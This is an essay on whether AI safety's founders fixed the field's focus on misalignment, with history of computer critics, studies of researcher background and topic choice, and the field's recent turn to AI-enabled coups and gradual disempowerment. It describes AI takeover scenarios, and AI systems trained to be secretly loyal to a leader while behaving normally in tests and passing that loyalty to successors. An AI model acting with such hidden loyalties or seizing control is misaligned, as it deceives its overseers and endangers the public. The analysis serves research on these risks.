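CPSR's first concern was error. It warned that a computer failure, a human mistake or both could start a nuclear war. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, which would have had to respond to an attack almost instantly. CPSR's members argued that its software would be too large and complex to trust, and that nobody could test it under the conditions of a real war. They made a similar objection to the Pentagon's plans for AI. Three of the group's leaders, Severo Ornstein,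 Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, wrote in 1984 that AI systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations" and should not make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

These warnings resemble AI safety in that they are about machines that do what nobody wants. But the computers in them have no aims of their own, so this is not quite an agency framing, and it is not a power framing either. Many CPSR members also opposed the arms race on political grounds, but they usually based their public case on what computers could not do, because that was their area of expertise.

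Within a decade the emphasis had moved to civil liberties. The Cold War was ending, and in 1991 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock to 17 minutes before midnight, the furthest it had ever been. CPSR was short of money, and its membership had fallen from a peak of 3,100 to 2,100 by 1991. The new Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties online, the largest donation CPSR had ever received. The next issue of CPSR's newsletter contained almost nothing about its old subjects.

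Two of the group's founders objected. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, complained that most of the civil liberties work came from "lawyers, not computer professionals", and Ornstein thought CPSR had no special expertise in the subject. Though their backgrounds had not changed, they could not keep the organization on its original course.

The gift was only part of the reason for the new emphasis. CPSR's newsletter had begun covering civil liberties in the mid-1980s, partly because its editors wanted variety and were receiving good articles. A 1988 CPSR report had already helped persuade the FBI to drop a plan to track people it had not charged with any crime. The money greatly expanded CPSR's work on an existing topic just as the older one was becoming less urgent. Many early members had also left or become less active, so the people who influenced the emphasis were CPSR's current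 members and staff, not its founders.

The EFF's founders are a better test of whether politics explains AI safety's priorities. John Gilmore was an outspoken libertarian who had made money in computing, and Mitch Kapor had founded a large software company. Gilmore was much closer to Yudkowsky, both politically and socially, than Horkheimer or Braverman was. Yet when the EFF began in 1990, it focused on the government's power over people who used computers. Libertarian politics and technology money were evidently compatible with either emphasis.

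Finn and DuPont also describe a contrast that supports the claim about founders. CPSR's members designed software and hardware in Silicon Valley, while many of the people who made the chips were immigrant women working with toxic chemicals. Those workers and the unions that tried to organize them fought over health, harassment and pay. The two groups worked in the same industry, in the same place and years, but worried about very different things. However, the chip workers could notice the chemicals without any theory, so the contrast shows the influence of their jobs more clearly than that of their origin or politics.

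CPSR had ties to the older traditions. The Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* shows that CPSR named its prize after Wiener, and earlier winners included Weizenbaum and Kristen Nygaard. CPSR also held the first American conference on participatory design, a method Scandinavian researchers had developed with trade unions.

### Comparing people who were nearly alike

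Comparisons between similar people come closer to Mill's method of difference. Wiener and John von Neumann were both mathematical prodigies from Jewish families, and both did military research in the Second World War. *Paradigms Past* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) says that they respected each other and briefly considered a joint research program, and treats the plan's failure as a lesson in the effects of personality and politics. After the war Wiener refused to help the military, while von Neumann, a fierce anti-Communist, became one of its most important advisers.

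The two men had similar origins and training but differed in whom they would work for, which seems to show that politics matters. The comparison does not show which danger of computers each man feared. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann worried that technology had outgrown the size of countries, and that its useful and dangerous forms could not be separated. Those worries are closer to the idea of a system nobody steers than to a warning about rulers or runaway machines.

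The pair is also famous because the two men chose so differently. A biographer looking for a moral contrast would naturally choose such a pair, which is another case of selection on the outcome. After the physicist Rudolf Peierls reviewed Heims's joint biography of them, he and Heims disagreed about whether the review had been fair, and Heims complained that Peierls seemed more concerned with defending von Neumann's memory than with the issues.

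Weizenbaum and Marvin Minsky both came from Jewish families, had studied mathematics, and worked at MIT on similar machines with Pentagon money. A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits Minsky with a story, much like Bostrom's paperclip example, in which a program meant to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Weizenbaum worried about officials who hide behind computers and about institutions that use them to avoid change.

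Weizenbaum's flight from Germany and his opposition to the Vietnam War might explain that difference, which the two men's patron and machines cannot. But he and Minsky also disagreed about what computers would become. Minsky predicted in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation, whereas Weizenbaum thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. Someone who expects machines to surpass people has more reason to worry about what the machines will do.

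Comparing Wiener's earlier and later views is more revealing, because his origin, training and employer stayed the same. In the 1954 edition of his book, Wiener wrote that the time was "not yet ripe" for designing a chess machine that learned, though he thought that time was probably not far off. By the end of 1959 he knew of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to beat Samuel, and he put loss of control first.

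Wiener had also come to expect much more of machines. Some programs follow a fixed policy, while others, like Samuel's, learn to improve theirs. A further program could improve the way such programs learn, and so on. Wiener now saw "no specific foreseeable limit" to this series. He thought the brain would remain superior at some level for a long time, but that this level would keep rising. His friends expected a machine to play chess at master level within 10 to 25 years, and one earned a master's rating in 1983, 24 years later.

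Wiener's emphasis most likely changed because the machines had changed. Other explanations are possible, since he had already compared learning machines to a djinnee in 1950, and in 1959 he was speaking to scientists instead of the general public. Samuel, unlike Wiener, saw no threat to people in the program, which he had written himself, though he also worked for IBM, which sold computers and had a reason to reassure its customers.

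### Machines, disciplines, patrons and politics

People's expectations of future machines explain these cases better than the machines they had. Turing warned of a takeover years before Samuel's program could beat its author. Good, Minsky and the later Wiener also expected machines to improve a great deal. Nobody fears a superior machine without thinking it possible, so this explanation is partly a truism. But expecting such machines doesn't necessarily lead to fearing them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also expects machines to surpass people and, as Burden et al. note, is much more optimistic about controlling them.

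Some evidence suggests that people's disciplines shape what they emphasize. Turing, Good, Wiener and Minsky all trained as mathematicians, and CPSR's computer scientists wrote about faulty software until lawyers brought in questions of law. Weizenbaum is a clear exception, and so is Kling, who had technical training but changed his subject. A discipline seems to affect which arguments people feel qualified to make, but not to decide what they worry about.

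Patrons could change how much work was done on a topic, as the EFF's gift did, but the effect could end before the money ran out or continue afterward. CPSR had spent the gift by about 1994. That year it helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which continued the civil liberties work under a former CPSR staff member.

Political climate probably explains some changes over time, including CPSR's loss of interest in nuclear war and the milder second edition of Wiener's book. It explains less well why people in the same place at the same time disagreed, as Weizenbaum and Minsky did. Both lived through the Vietnam War but drew different lessons from it, or perhaps none that affected their work on computers.

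### Whether background decides who enters a discipline

A defender of the claim about founders could reasonably reply to much of this that discipline may be how background has its effect, rather than a rival explanation. Class, sex or politics may influence who studies decision theory and who studies sociology, and the discipline then influences what they write about. Comparing two mathematicians would hide such an effect, because both have already been selected into the same discipline.

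Imagine that 60 percent of people from background A enter technical fields and 20 percent of people from background B do. In technical fields, 70 percent of people put misalignment first, compared with 10 percent elsewhere, whatever their background. The share of each group that puts misalignment first is then

A: (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 46 percent

B: (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 22 percent

Background makes a difference of 24 percentage points when all fields are combined, but none within any single field. A researcher who compared only people with the same training would wrongly conclude that background has no effect.

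The logic is sound, but the founders' biographies are weak evidence of such a filter. Wiener, Horkheimer and Braverman all came from Jewish families, but they became a mathematician, a philosopher and a coppersmith. Bostrom and Horkheimer both trained in philosophy but had very different concerns. Fifteen or twenty unusual people cannot show how background affects the choice of a discipline, and most members of any discipline never start a field.

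If founders' social background affects a field's emphasis only through their discipline, sociologists from the same background as AI safety's founders would have given the field a different emphasis, while decision theorists from other backgrounds would not. Anyone who wanted to change the field's priorities would then have more reason to recruit from other departments than from other social groups.

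A person's worries can also shape their training. Yudkowsky, who had no university department to shape him, set out to build a superintelligent machine and taught himself much of what he thought the task required. His interest in such machines therefore helps explain his training at least as well as the reverse.

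## What measured studies say about researchers' backgrounds and their topics

Medical research offers far more cases than the history of computer criticism. Its hundreds of thousands of patents, papers and grant applications let statisticians compare people who work on similar things but differ in sex or race. Several large studies have found an association, usually modest, between people's sex or race and the topics they choose.

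### Women inventors and women's health

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) examined American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 in *Who do we invent for?*. There were 441,504 of these patents, according to Koning's article in The Conversation, *Too few women get to invent*. National Library of Medicine software used each patent's title, abstract and opening text to classify it as focused on women, men or neither. All-female teams were 35 percent more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health, according to IESE Insight, a publication of Samila's business school.

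An earlier draft, Koning, Samila and Ferguson's *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), explains the method in detail. The researchers inferred inventors' sex from their first names and compared patents of the same year, category and team size. They controlled for team size because larger teams are more likely to include a woman. Teams with at least one woman were 19 percent more likely to focus on women, and teams led by a woman were 26 percent more likely to do so.

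In the draft, the researchers also tested whether the effect of a woman leader arose because women work on different diseases. At least two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared patents on the same narrow disease. Diabetes, for example, is about equally common in both sexes, but an inventor can choose to work on the kind that occurs in pregnancy. Background therefore seems to influence topics within a specialty as well as the choice of specialty.

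Patent records cannot prove that the inventors' sex caused the difference, since women may join laboratories that already work on women's health. Koning and colleagues tried to account for rising demand by using surgical patents, a category few women had entered, to gauge demand for new drugs. The link between inventors' sex and their topics hardly changed, but they did not claim to have proved causation. In a later paper, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (2020), they found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of women among a research area's inventors was associated with a 1.2-point higher share of patents focused on women. This held only where women led the teams. People in supporting roles probably had little say over the topic, whereas the founder of a field has a great deal.

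### Shifting the odds of a topic

In the 2019 draft, the base rate of patents focused on women was 12.8 percent, and a woman on the team added 2.5 percentage points. For 1,000 patents, that means

1,000 × 12.8% = 128 without the increase

1,000 × 15.3% = 153 with it

The inventors' sex has a real effect on the odds of a topic, amounting to 25 extra patents here, but 847 of the 1,000 have some other focus even with a woman on the team.

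The argument about founders also reasons backward, from a field's topic to the people who chose it. By 2010 about 35 percent of biomedical patents had at least one woman inventor. If the rates above applied that year, the chance that a patent focused on women had a woman on its team was

(0.35 × 0.153) / (0.35 × 0.153 + 0.65 × 0.128) ≈ 39 percent

Someone who learns the topic should raise the estimate only from 35 to 39 percent.

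According to The Conversation, if there had been equal numbers of male and female inventors from 1976 to 2010, there would have been 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12 percent. Those inventions would equal only about 1.5 percent of all the patents in the sample, but they could matter a great deal to patients.

### Race and topics in American science

Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, studied 5.4 million articles from 2008 to 2019 and their 1.6 million American first authors. They estimated race from surnames, using census figures. If 70 percent of people with a surname were Black and 30 percent were white, an article by someone with that surname counted as 0.7 of an article by a Black author and 0.3 of one by a white author. A statistical model grouped the articles into topics by the words that tend to appear together,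 with 300 topics for the social sciences and humanities and 200 for health.

Black authors wrote more than their share of the articles on racial discrimination, Latino authors on immigrants, and women on gender-based violence and nursing. White authors were spread most evenly over the topics, partly because they were the majority and so dominated the averages. Knowing that an author is white therefore helps little in guessing the topic, which weakens the explanation that AI safety focuses on misalignment because its founders were white men. The findings fit better with the claim that people who were absent from the field would have raised other subjects.

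Kozlowski and colleagues estimated the size of such an absence. If authors over the previous 40 years had matched the makeup of the 2010 American population, they would have written 29 percent more articles on public health and 18 percent more on mental health. They call this estimate coarse. It assumes that the missing scientists would have chosen topics much as the present members of their groups do. The study also cannot separate what people wanted to study from what supervisors and employers steered them toward.

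Grant applications come closer to showing what scientists want to do, because applicants for the R01, a major research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), propose their own projects. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) sorted 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 into 150 topics by the similarity of their wording. Eight topics, which emphasized health disparities and work with patients, accounted for 37.5 percent of Black scientists' applications. Half of Black scientists' applications involved human subjects, compared with 32 percent of white scientists'. Another eight topics had no Black applicants, but some of these absences may be due to chance, since only about 2 percent of all applicants were Black and the smallest topic had 54 applications.

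The NIH funded 10.7 percent of Black scientists' applications and 17.7 percent of white scientists'. Among applications that reviewers discussed in full, allowing for topic, along with the applicants' records and institutions, reduced the remaining gap from 3.2 to 2.5 percentage points, or by about 21 percent. Topic mattered much less at the earlier stage, when reviewers chose which applications to discuss.

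Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers preferred some topics to others. A re-analysis, *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, points out that the NIH in effect runs 24 separate competitions, because each of its institutes and centers has its own money and priorities. Reviewers scored the topics that Black scientists favored about as well as others, but those topics mostly went to institutes with lower award rates. A scientist's background may therefore influence which project gets proposed, while the way a funder divides its budget affects whether the project goes ahead.

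### How founding periods leave marks

Founders can shape a field for long only if their choices persist after other people join it. Sociologists call one way this happens imprinting. Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations keep features of the period in which their kind first appeared. Farming, for instance, took shape before the factory and still relied heavily on family labor in the twentieth century. Stinchcombe thought such features survive because they still work, because people acquire interests and beliefs that protect them, or because no competitor forces a change.

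In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik described imprinting as a process with a sensitive period, a short time when an organization is unusually open to influence. During this period it takes on features of its surroundings, which it keeps after the surroundings have changed. These features can fade, and a later upheaval can open another sensitive period that adds new features to the old ones.

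Marquis and Tilcsik count individual founders among the sources of imprints, along with the technology and institutions of the time. Two institutes that opened in the same year under very different founders might therefore turn out alike. Anyone founding an AI safety institute in 2000 would have had no advanced AI systems to study and no owners of such systems to criticize. Imprinting could explain why the field's early emphasis lasted even if the founders' backgrounds didn't cause that emphasis.

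*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) measures how much a leading scientist's presence keeps a field from changing. It studies 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The timing of a death usually has little to do with the state of the science, so a change afterward probably results from the scientist's absence. The paper compares 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

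After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written about 11 percent of the papers. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while other people's would rise from 89 to about 97. The effect grew over the following years. The newcomers drew on different literature, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

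Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they avoided challenging the star researchers, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. Even after a star died, fewer newcomers entered fields where the surviving collaborators formed a close-knit group. This is better causal evidence than the patents provide, but it shows the effect of a leader's presence, not of the leader's sex, training or politics. A field can also change direction while its founders are alive, as AI safety did when it took up concentrated power.

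### Studies of AI researchers

Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, looked up 750 prominent researchers in language technology, 50 for each of 15 search terms. Women made up 34 percent (about 51 of 150) of the researchers found under "fairness", "bias" and "ethics", and 18 percent (about 108 of 600) of those found under 12 other subjects, such as machine translation. The odds of working on fairness were about 2.3 times as high for a woman in the sample as for a man, though two-thirds of the fairness researchers were men.

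Tint offers several explanations, including personal interest, role models, and a warmer welcome in fairness research than elsewhere, but the data cannot separate them. Convenience also influences which topics researchers choose. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 80 percent dealt with gender. Researchers most often explained this focus by saying that gender is one of the easiest biases to study, because large labeled data sets already exist.

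*Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Selection* (2026) found that men wrote more than their share of the papers on information ethics in library and information science, where the balance of the sexes differed from the average in 14 of 17 topics. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) found no difference between men and women in awareness of AI risks among 139 students, but computing and data students were more aware than other students. This suggests that training may influence awareness, though being aware of risks is not the same as choosing to study them, and so small a sample could miss a modest difference between the sexes.

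The evidence on whether researchers' topics vary with their employer is mixed. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found minimal differences in content between purely academic papers and joint university–company papers at two leading conferences. This may be because university researchers were usually first authors on the joint papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared 1,527 company papers on generative AI with 3,578 university papers and found that the two groups differed in research focus.

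*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* comes closest to measuring the divide between misalignment and power, though it did not measure researchers' personal backgrounds. It covers 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. Of the collaborations, 83.1 percent stayed within one camp. That figure rose to 90.7 percent when the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, so a few people provide many of the links between the camps. The separation partly depends on labels, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both sides. Such a network could help early priorities survive, because newcomers mostly work with people who already share them.

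Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to name the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most. Power centralization came second to weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5 percent of the experts chose it. Misalignment was not in the top five. The power centralization category also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is probably why some experts chose it. The paper reports the answers only in aggregate, so readers cannot tell whether experts' worries differed by background.

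### From medicine to a small new field

Koning and colleagues explicitly limited their argument to inventions for the human body. A woman with endometriosis has direct knowledge of a problem that her male colleagues may overlook. Nobody has such experience of a superintelligent machine, but people differ in their experience of police, employers and welfare offices. Background might therefore affect interest in power more than interest in misalignment.

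Researchers' backgrounds could also affect their topics more in a new field than in medicine. In the 2019 draft, the effect was largest for inventors who worked alone and for the earliest decade, when more questions about women's health were unexplored. AI safety in 2000 was smaller and less explored than any branch of medicine. But an average effect over thousands of people is a poor guide to what two people will do. If background changed the topic in 25 cases out of 1,000, as in the patents, the chance that it changed the topic of either of two founders would be only about 5 percent. Azoulay and colleagues likewise warn against applying their results to fields where people collaborate differently.

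The founders of AI safety differed from the older critics of computers more clearly in politics than in sex or ethnicity, but none of these studies measured researchers' politics. Statisticians can estimate the sex and race of millions of authors from names and census tables, but publication records seldom show how someone votes. Yudkowsky's libertarianism or Horkheimer's Marxism could have a much larger effect than sex and race do in medicine, or almost none.

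## How AI safety came to study concentrated power

Researchers' politics are hard to measure, but AI safety's later history provides another way to test the claim that founders fix a field's emphasis. If the claim is right, AI safety should have kept putting misalignment first while Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the people around them were influential. By 2025, however, some established researchers in the field were writing about people who might use obedient AI systems to seize power, and about societies that might stop needing their citizens.

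### Interviews in 2023 and early 2024

A few years earlier, misalignment was still the main concern. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an introduction for readers of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton focused on AI systems that plan strategically and seek power for themselves. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

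Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project of the research organization FAR AI, asked 17 AI safety experts how such a disaster might happen. Seven at least partly accepted the story of a misaligned AI that seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may have held either view, because the interviewer counted only opinions that people volunteered.

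One of the experts, Nora Belrose, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 percent and the chance of a disastrous concentration of wealth and power at around 5 percent. Belrose argued that most people can contribute something to the economy through their work, which limits how poor the average person can become. If AI does everything better, that limit might disappear.

Alex Turner, who rejected the usual account of AI takeover, pointed out that language models were good at understanding what people mean. Someone who asks for a short program in a few words usually gets it, without having to rule out every literal misreading. Turner thought an AI might still take over a country, but only because a person had told it to. Norbert Wiener had feared that machines would carry out orders as literally as the monkey's paw grants wishes. If they are less literal than he feared, it matters more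 who gives the orders.

Nine of the 17 experts thought the field relied too much on abstract arguments such as those in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Four complained that many people adopted the views of a few leaders, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, without thinking enough for themselves. The founders were evidently still influential, though some senior people had begun to resist them. The interviews may understate that influence, because the interviewer sought varied opinions and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available.

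### Coups that need fewer people

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-enabled coups*, on how a small group could use AI to seize power. They started from ordinary coups. AXRP's podcast interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI.

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs other people to help, and any of them may refuse or warn the authorities. Suppose that a plot needs ten officers and that each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is

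0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent

If AI systems replace eight of the officers and always obey, the chance rises to

0.9² = 81 percent

The numbers are invented, and real officers watch one another before they decide. But the example shows how a plot becomes safer for its leader as it needs fewer people.

Hadshar, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, describes several ways to obtain such obedience. A government could openly train military AI to obey its leader instead of the law. A company could make its systems secretly loyal to its chief, while they behaved normally in tests. If those systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached the systems used by the army. A group with a large lead in hacking could take over or disable someone else's military systems. The force need not be large, since a few battalions have sometimes seized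 a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

Wiener's "gadget worshiper," too, was attracted to machines because they obey. The Pentagon computer program that falsified reports of the bombing of Cambodia is a cruder precedent for secret loyalties in AI. That program could only mislead people, whereas a secretly loyal AI in charge of weapons could also use them.

A commenter below the paper on the forum LessWrong argues that the leader of such a coup would have to trust the AI, because few people would be left to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself and act against everyone, including the leader. Hadshar notes that this fear might discourage some would-be rulers.

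Researchers who worry about such coups also disagree about whom to fear most. According to *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's introduction to the profile, some mainly fear the chief executive of an AI company and others a head of state. Friedrich Pollock and Franz Neumann had a similar dispute about officials and owners in Nazi Germany. The disagreement affects the remedy, as it did then. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but might make it easier for an official.

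### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared three months before the paper on coups, describes how people could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. People can vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think more of people's influence comes from being needed than from these actions.

The political scientist Charles Tilly had argued that European rulers became more responsive to their subjects because they needed taxes and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. To see why the source of the money matters, suppose that a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. A crackdown on dissent would make people work 10 percent less. It would cost the government

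10% × $80 billion = $8 billion

If taxes on AI companies supplied $95 billion and people's work only $5 billion, the same crackdown would cost

10% × $5 billion = $0.5 billion

Governments also depend on people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs human police and soldiers, who may refuse to attack a population that includes their own families. AI could do this work without refusing and help the state stop protests before they grew.

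Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing the money among citizens, would solve the economic problem in a way that makes the political one worse. Citizens would depend on the government for their income instead of funding it through their taxes, which would give it more power over them and leave them with less influence over it.

Oil states are good evidence that this can happen, but it is not inevitable. Norway had firm democratic institutions before it found oil in the North Sea, and it kept them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment also share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress slowed for a few decades, voters would have more time to protect themselves.

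In *Gradual Disempowerment*, employers eventually need no workers, so strikes lose their power. The pharaohs' tomb builders, for example, could not have won their grain by striking if machines had cut the stone. Pollock's forecast about automation came close to this argument. Harry Braverman's theory is less similar than it looks, because the employers he described made each worker easier to replace but still had to hire somebody, so a union could shut the factory.

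The paper also differs from most older criticism over who might end up with power. It accepts that a small group might gain it, but suggests that it might pass to AI systems instead, because they would make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to supervise. This is closer to Jacques Ellul's view that nobody controls technology than to Wiener's fear of the powerful.

### Old conclusions from other sources

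Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Wiener, Ellul, Langdon Winner, Joseph Weizenbaum, Braverman or Shoshana Zuboff, the older critics they most resemble. They relied on economists, political scientists such as Tilly, and earlier AI safety work. They quote MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in a 2024 article on competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people," which is almost exactly what Ellul had argued seventy years earlier.

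The older ideas may still have reached them indirectly. They cite an article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe on technological determinism, a subject on which Ellul and Winner are standard reading. They also cite Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which quotes Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. AI safety researchers seem to remember Wiener mainly for that warning and much less for his letter to the auto workers' union.

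However they got there, people in AI safety reached a central idea of the older critics, that rulers and employers behave better when they need the people below them. The backgrounds of the field's founders did not prevent this.

### The people who changed the subject

Most of these researchers already worked in AI safety. According to AXRP, Davidson had worked on takeoff speeds, or how quickly AI might advance far beyond human ability, and had turned to coups more recently. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had also co-written a 2020 research agenda on AI and human survival and was one of the 17 experts FAR AI interviewed. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and questioned Davidson about coups, was another. In his earlier interview with FAR AI, Filan had imagined AI systems that run the economy without people and leave them something like a wildlife preserve.

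Davidson had the same origin and schooling when he studied takeoff speeds as when he studied coups, so neither can explain why he changed topics. Wiener's origin and schooling likewise can't explain his change of emphasis in the 1950s.

Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks also included a repressive world government and a slow decline in which evolution erodes what people value. Kulveit and colleagues cite his account of that decline as a forerunner of their own argument. Dafoe, a political scientist, later set up a research program on AI governance at Bostrom's Oxford institute. The founders of AI safety had thought of concentrated power early on, but for many years few people in the field did research on it.

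That probably changed mostly because machines became more capable. Turner's argument depended on seeing language models follow instructions, which nobody could have seen in 2002. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* likewise cites AI's progress on long tasks as a reason to think that hard-to-reverse steps could come within five years.

Outside criticism may have helped bring about the change. Eight of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought AI safety was too insular, and two of them said it had been too quick to dismiss the concerns of AI ethics researchers, including concentrated power. But critics had been making such points for years, so their criticism does not explain why the change came when it did. The new American administration that took office in January 2025 does not easily explain the timing either, because *Gradual Disempowerment*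 came out that same month and must have been started earlier.

People who had worked among the founders' admirers changed the subject of AI safety themselves, and some had expressed their doubts before Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024. A defender of the claim about founders could cite the closure as a sign that their influence was fading, since fields in the life sciences often change after a star scientist dies. But the new papers in those fields came from outsiders.

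Most newcomers joined later, by invitation. *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, from Forethought, the institute where Davidson works, offered money and advice to people who wanted to work on the problem, even if they seemed to lack the right expertise. Applications closed in February 2026. Longview's call, which closed that July, included money for academics to teach less and for others to retrain.

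### How small the new subject still is

The change looks much smaller when measured by the number of people doing the work. 80,000 Hours knew of only "a few dozen people" working to prevent AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who did so full time. If that means 36 people, it is 9 percent of the 400 people Hilton counted in the field in 2023, and the true share was smaller because the field had grown since then. The survey of experts by Saeri and colleagues suggests that far more people worry about the problem than work on it.

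Funding was also scarce. *AI safety funder bulletin* roughly estimates that the main funders of AI safety gave $550 million in 2025. As of that September, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant program on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million. Even if the program had spent all of it that year, that would have been about 0.7 percent of the total. Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses, and the real share was probably higher because private donors also funded some work on power. It would still have to be many times higher to rival the funding for misalignment.

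Funding grew in 2026. Longview expected each grant to be between $100,000 and $2 million a year, across twelve areas. Twenty grants at the top of that range would cost $40 million a year, about 11 percent of the $350 million that, according to the bulletin, Longview is expected to direct to AI safety in 2026.

The official ranking of problems has changed less than the funding. 80,000 Hours published its profile of power concentration in April 2025 and updated it that December. The organization now places extreme power concentration among the core problems on its list of the world's most pressing problems, but gradual disempowerment only among the "emerging priorities". Its top-rated problem is still AI that seeks power for itself. It also advises most people to keep power concentration in mind instead of working on it directly, partly because clumsy work could give ambitious people ideas.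 This lasting preference for the original topic is what we would expect from imprinting.

Some people in AI safety also have a reason to tolerate concentrated power. If only one company or country could build advanced AI, it would have no competitors and could take more care over misalignment. Hadshar takes this argument seriously but replies that the race to become that single developer might make everyone more reckless. She also thinks some measures help against both dangers. An audit for hidden goals, for example, could find a loyalty that an executive had planted as well as an aim nobody had intended.

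Such audits are technical, but Longview Philanthropy also treats concentrated power as a political problem. Although it wants methods for detecting secret loyalties, tamper-proof logs of how companies train their models, and AI systems that refuse illegal orders, only about three of its twelve areas are mainly about building or training AI. Others concern surveillance law, control of autonomous weapons, and how legislatures and courts can supervise a government that uses AI. Longview also wants people to design policies for AI companies, including limits on what they supply to governments and published rules for the models they build for armies or for their own use.

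The new work still differs from the older traditions because it deals mainly with future machines. Longview asked applicants to focus on extreme concentration of power through future AI, and to avoid "adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". A study of how Australians might have defended themselves against Robodebt would probably not have qualified, unless it also showed how the same defense would work against a government with far more capable machines.
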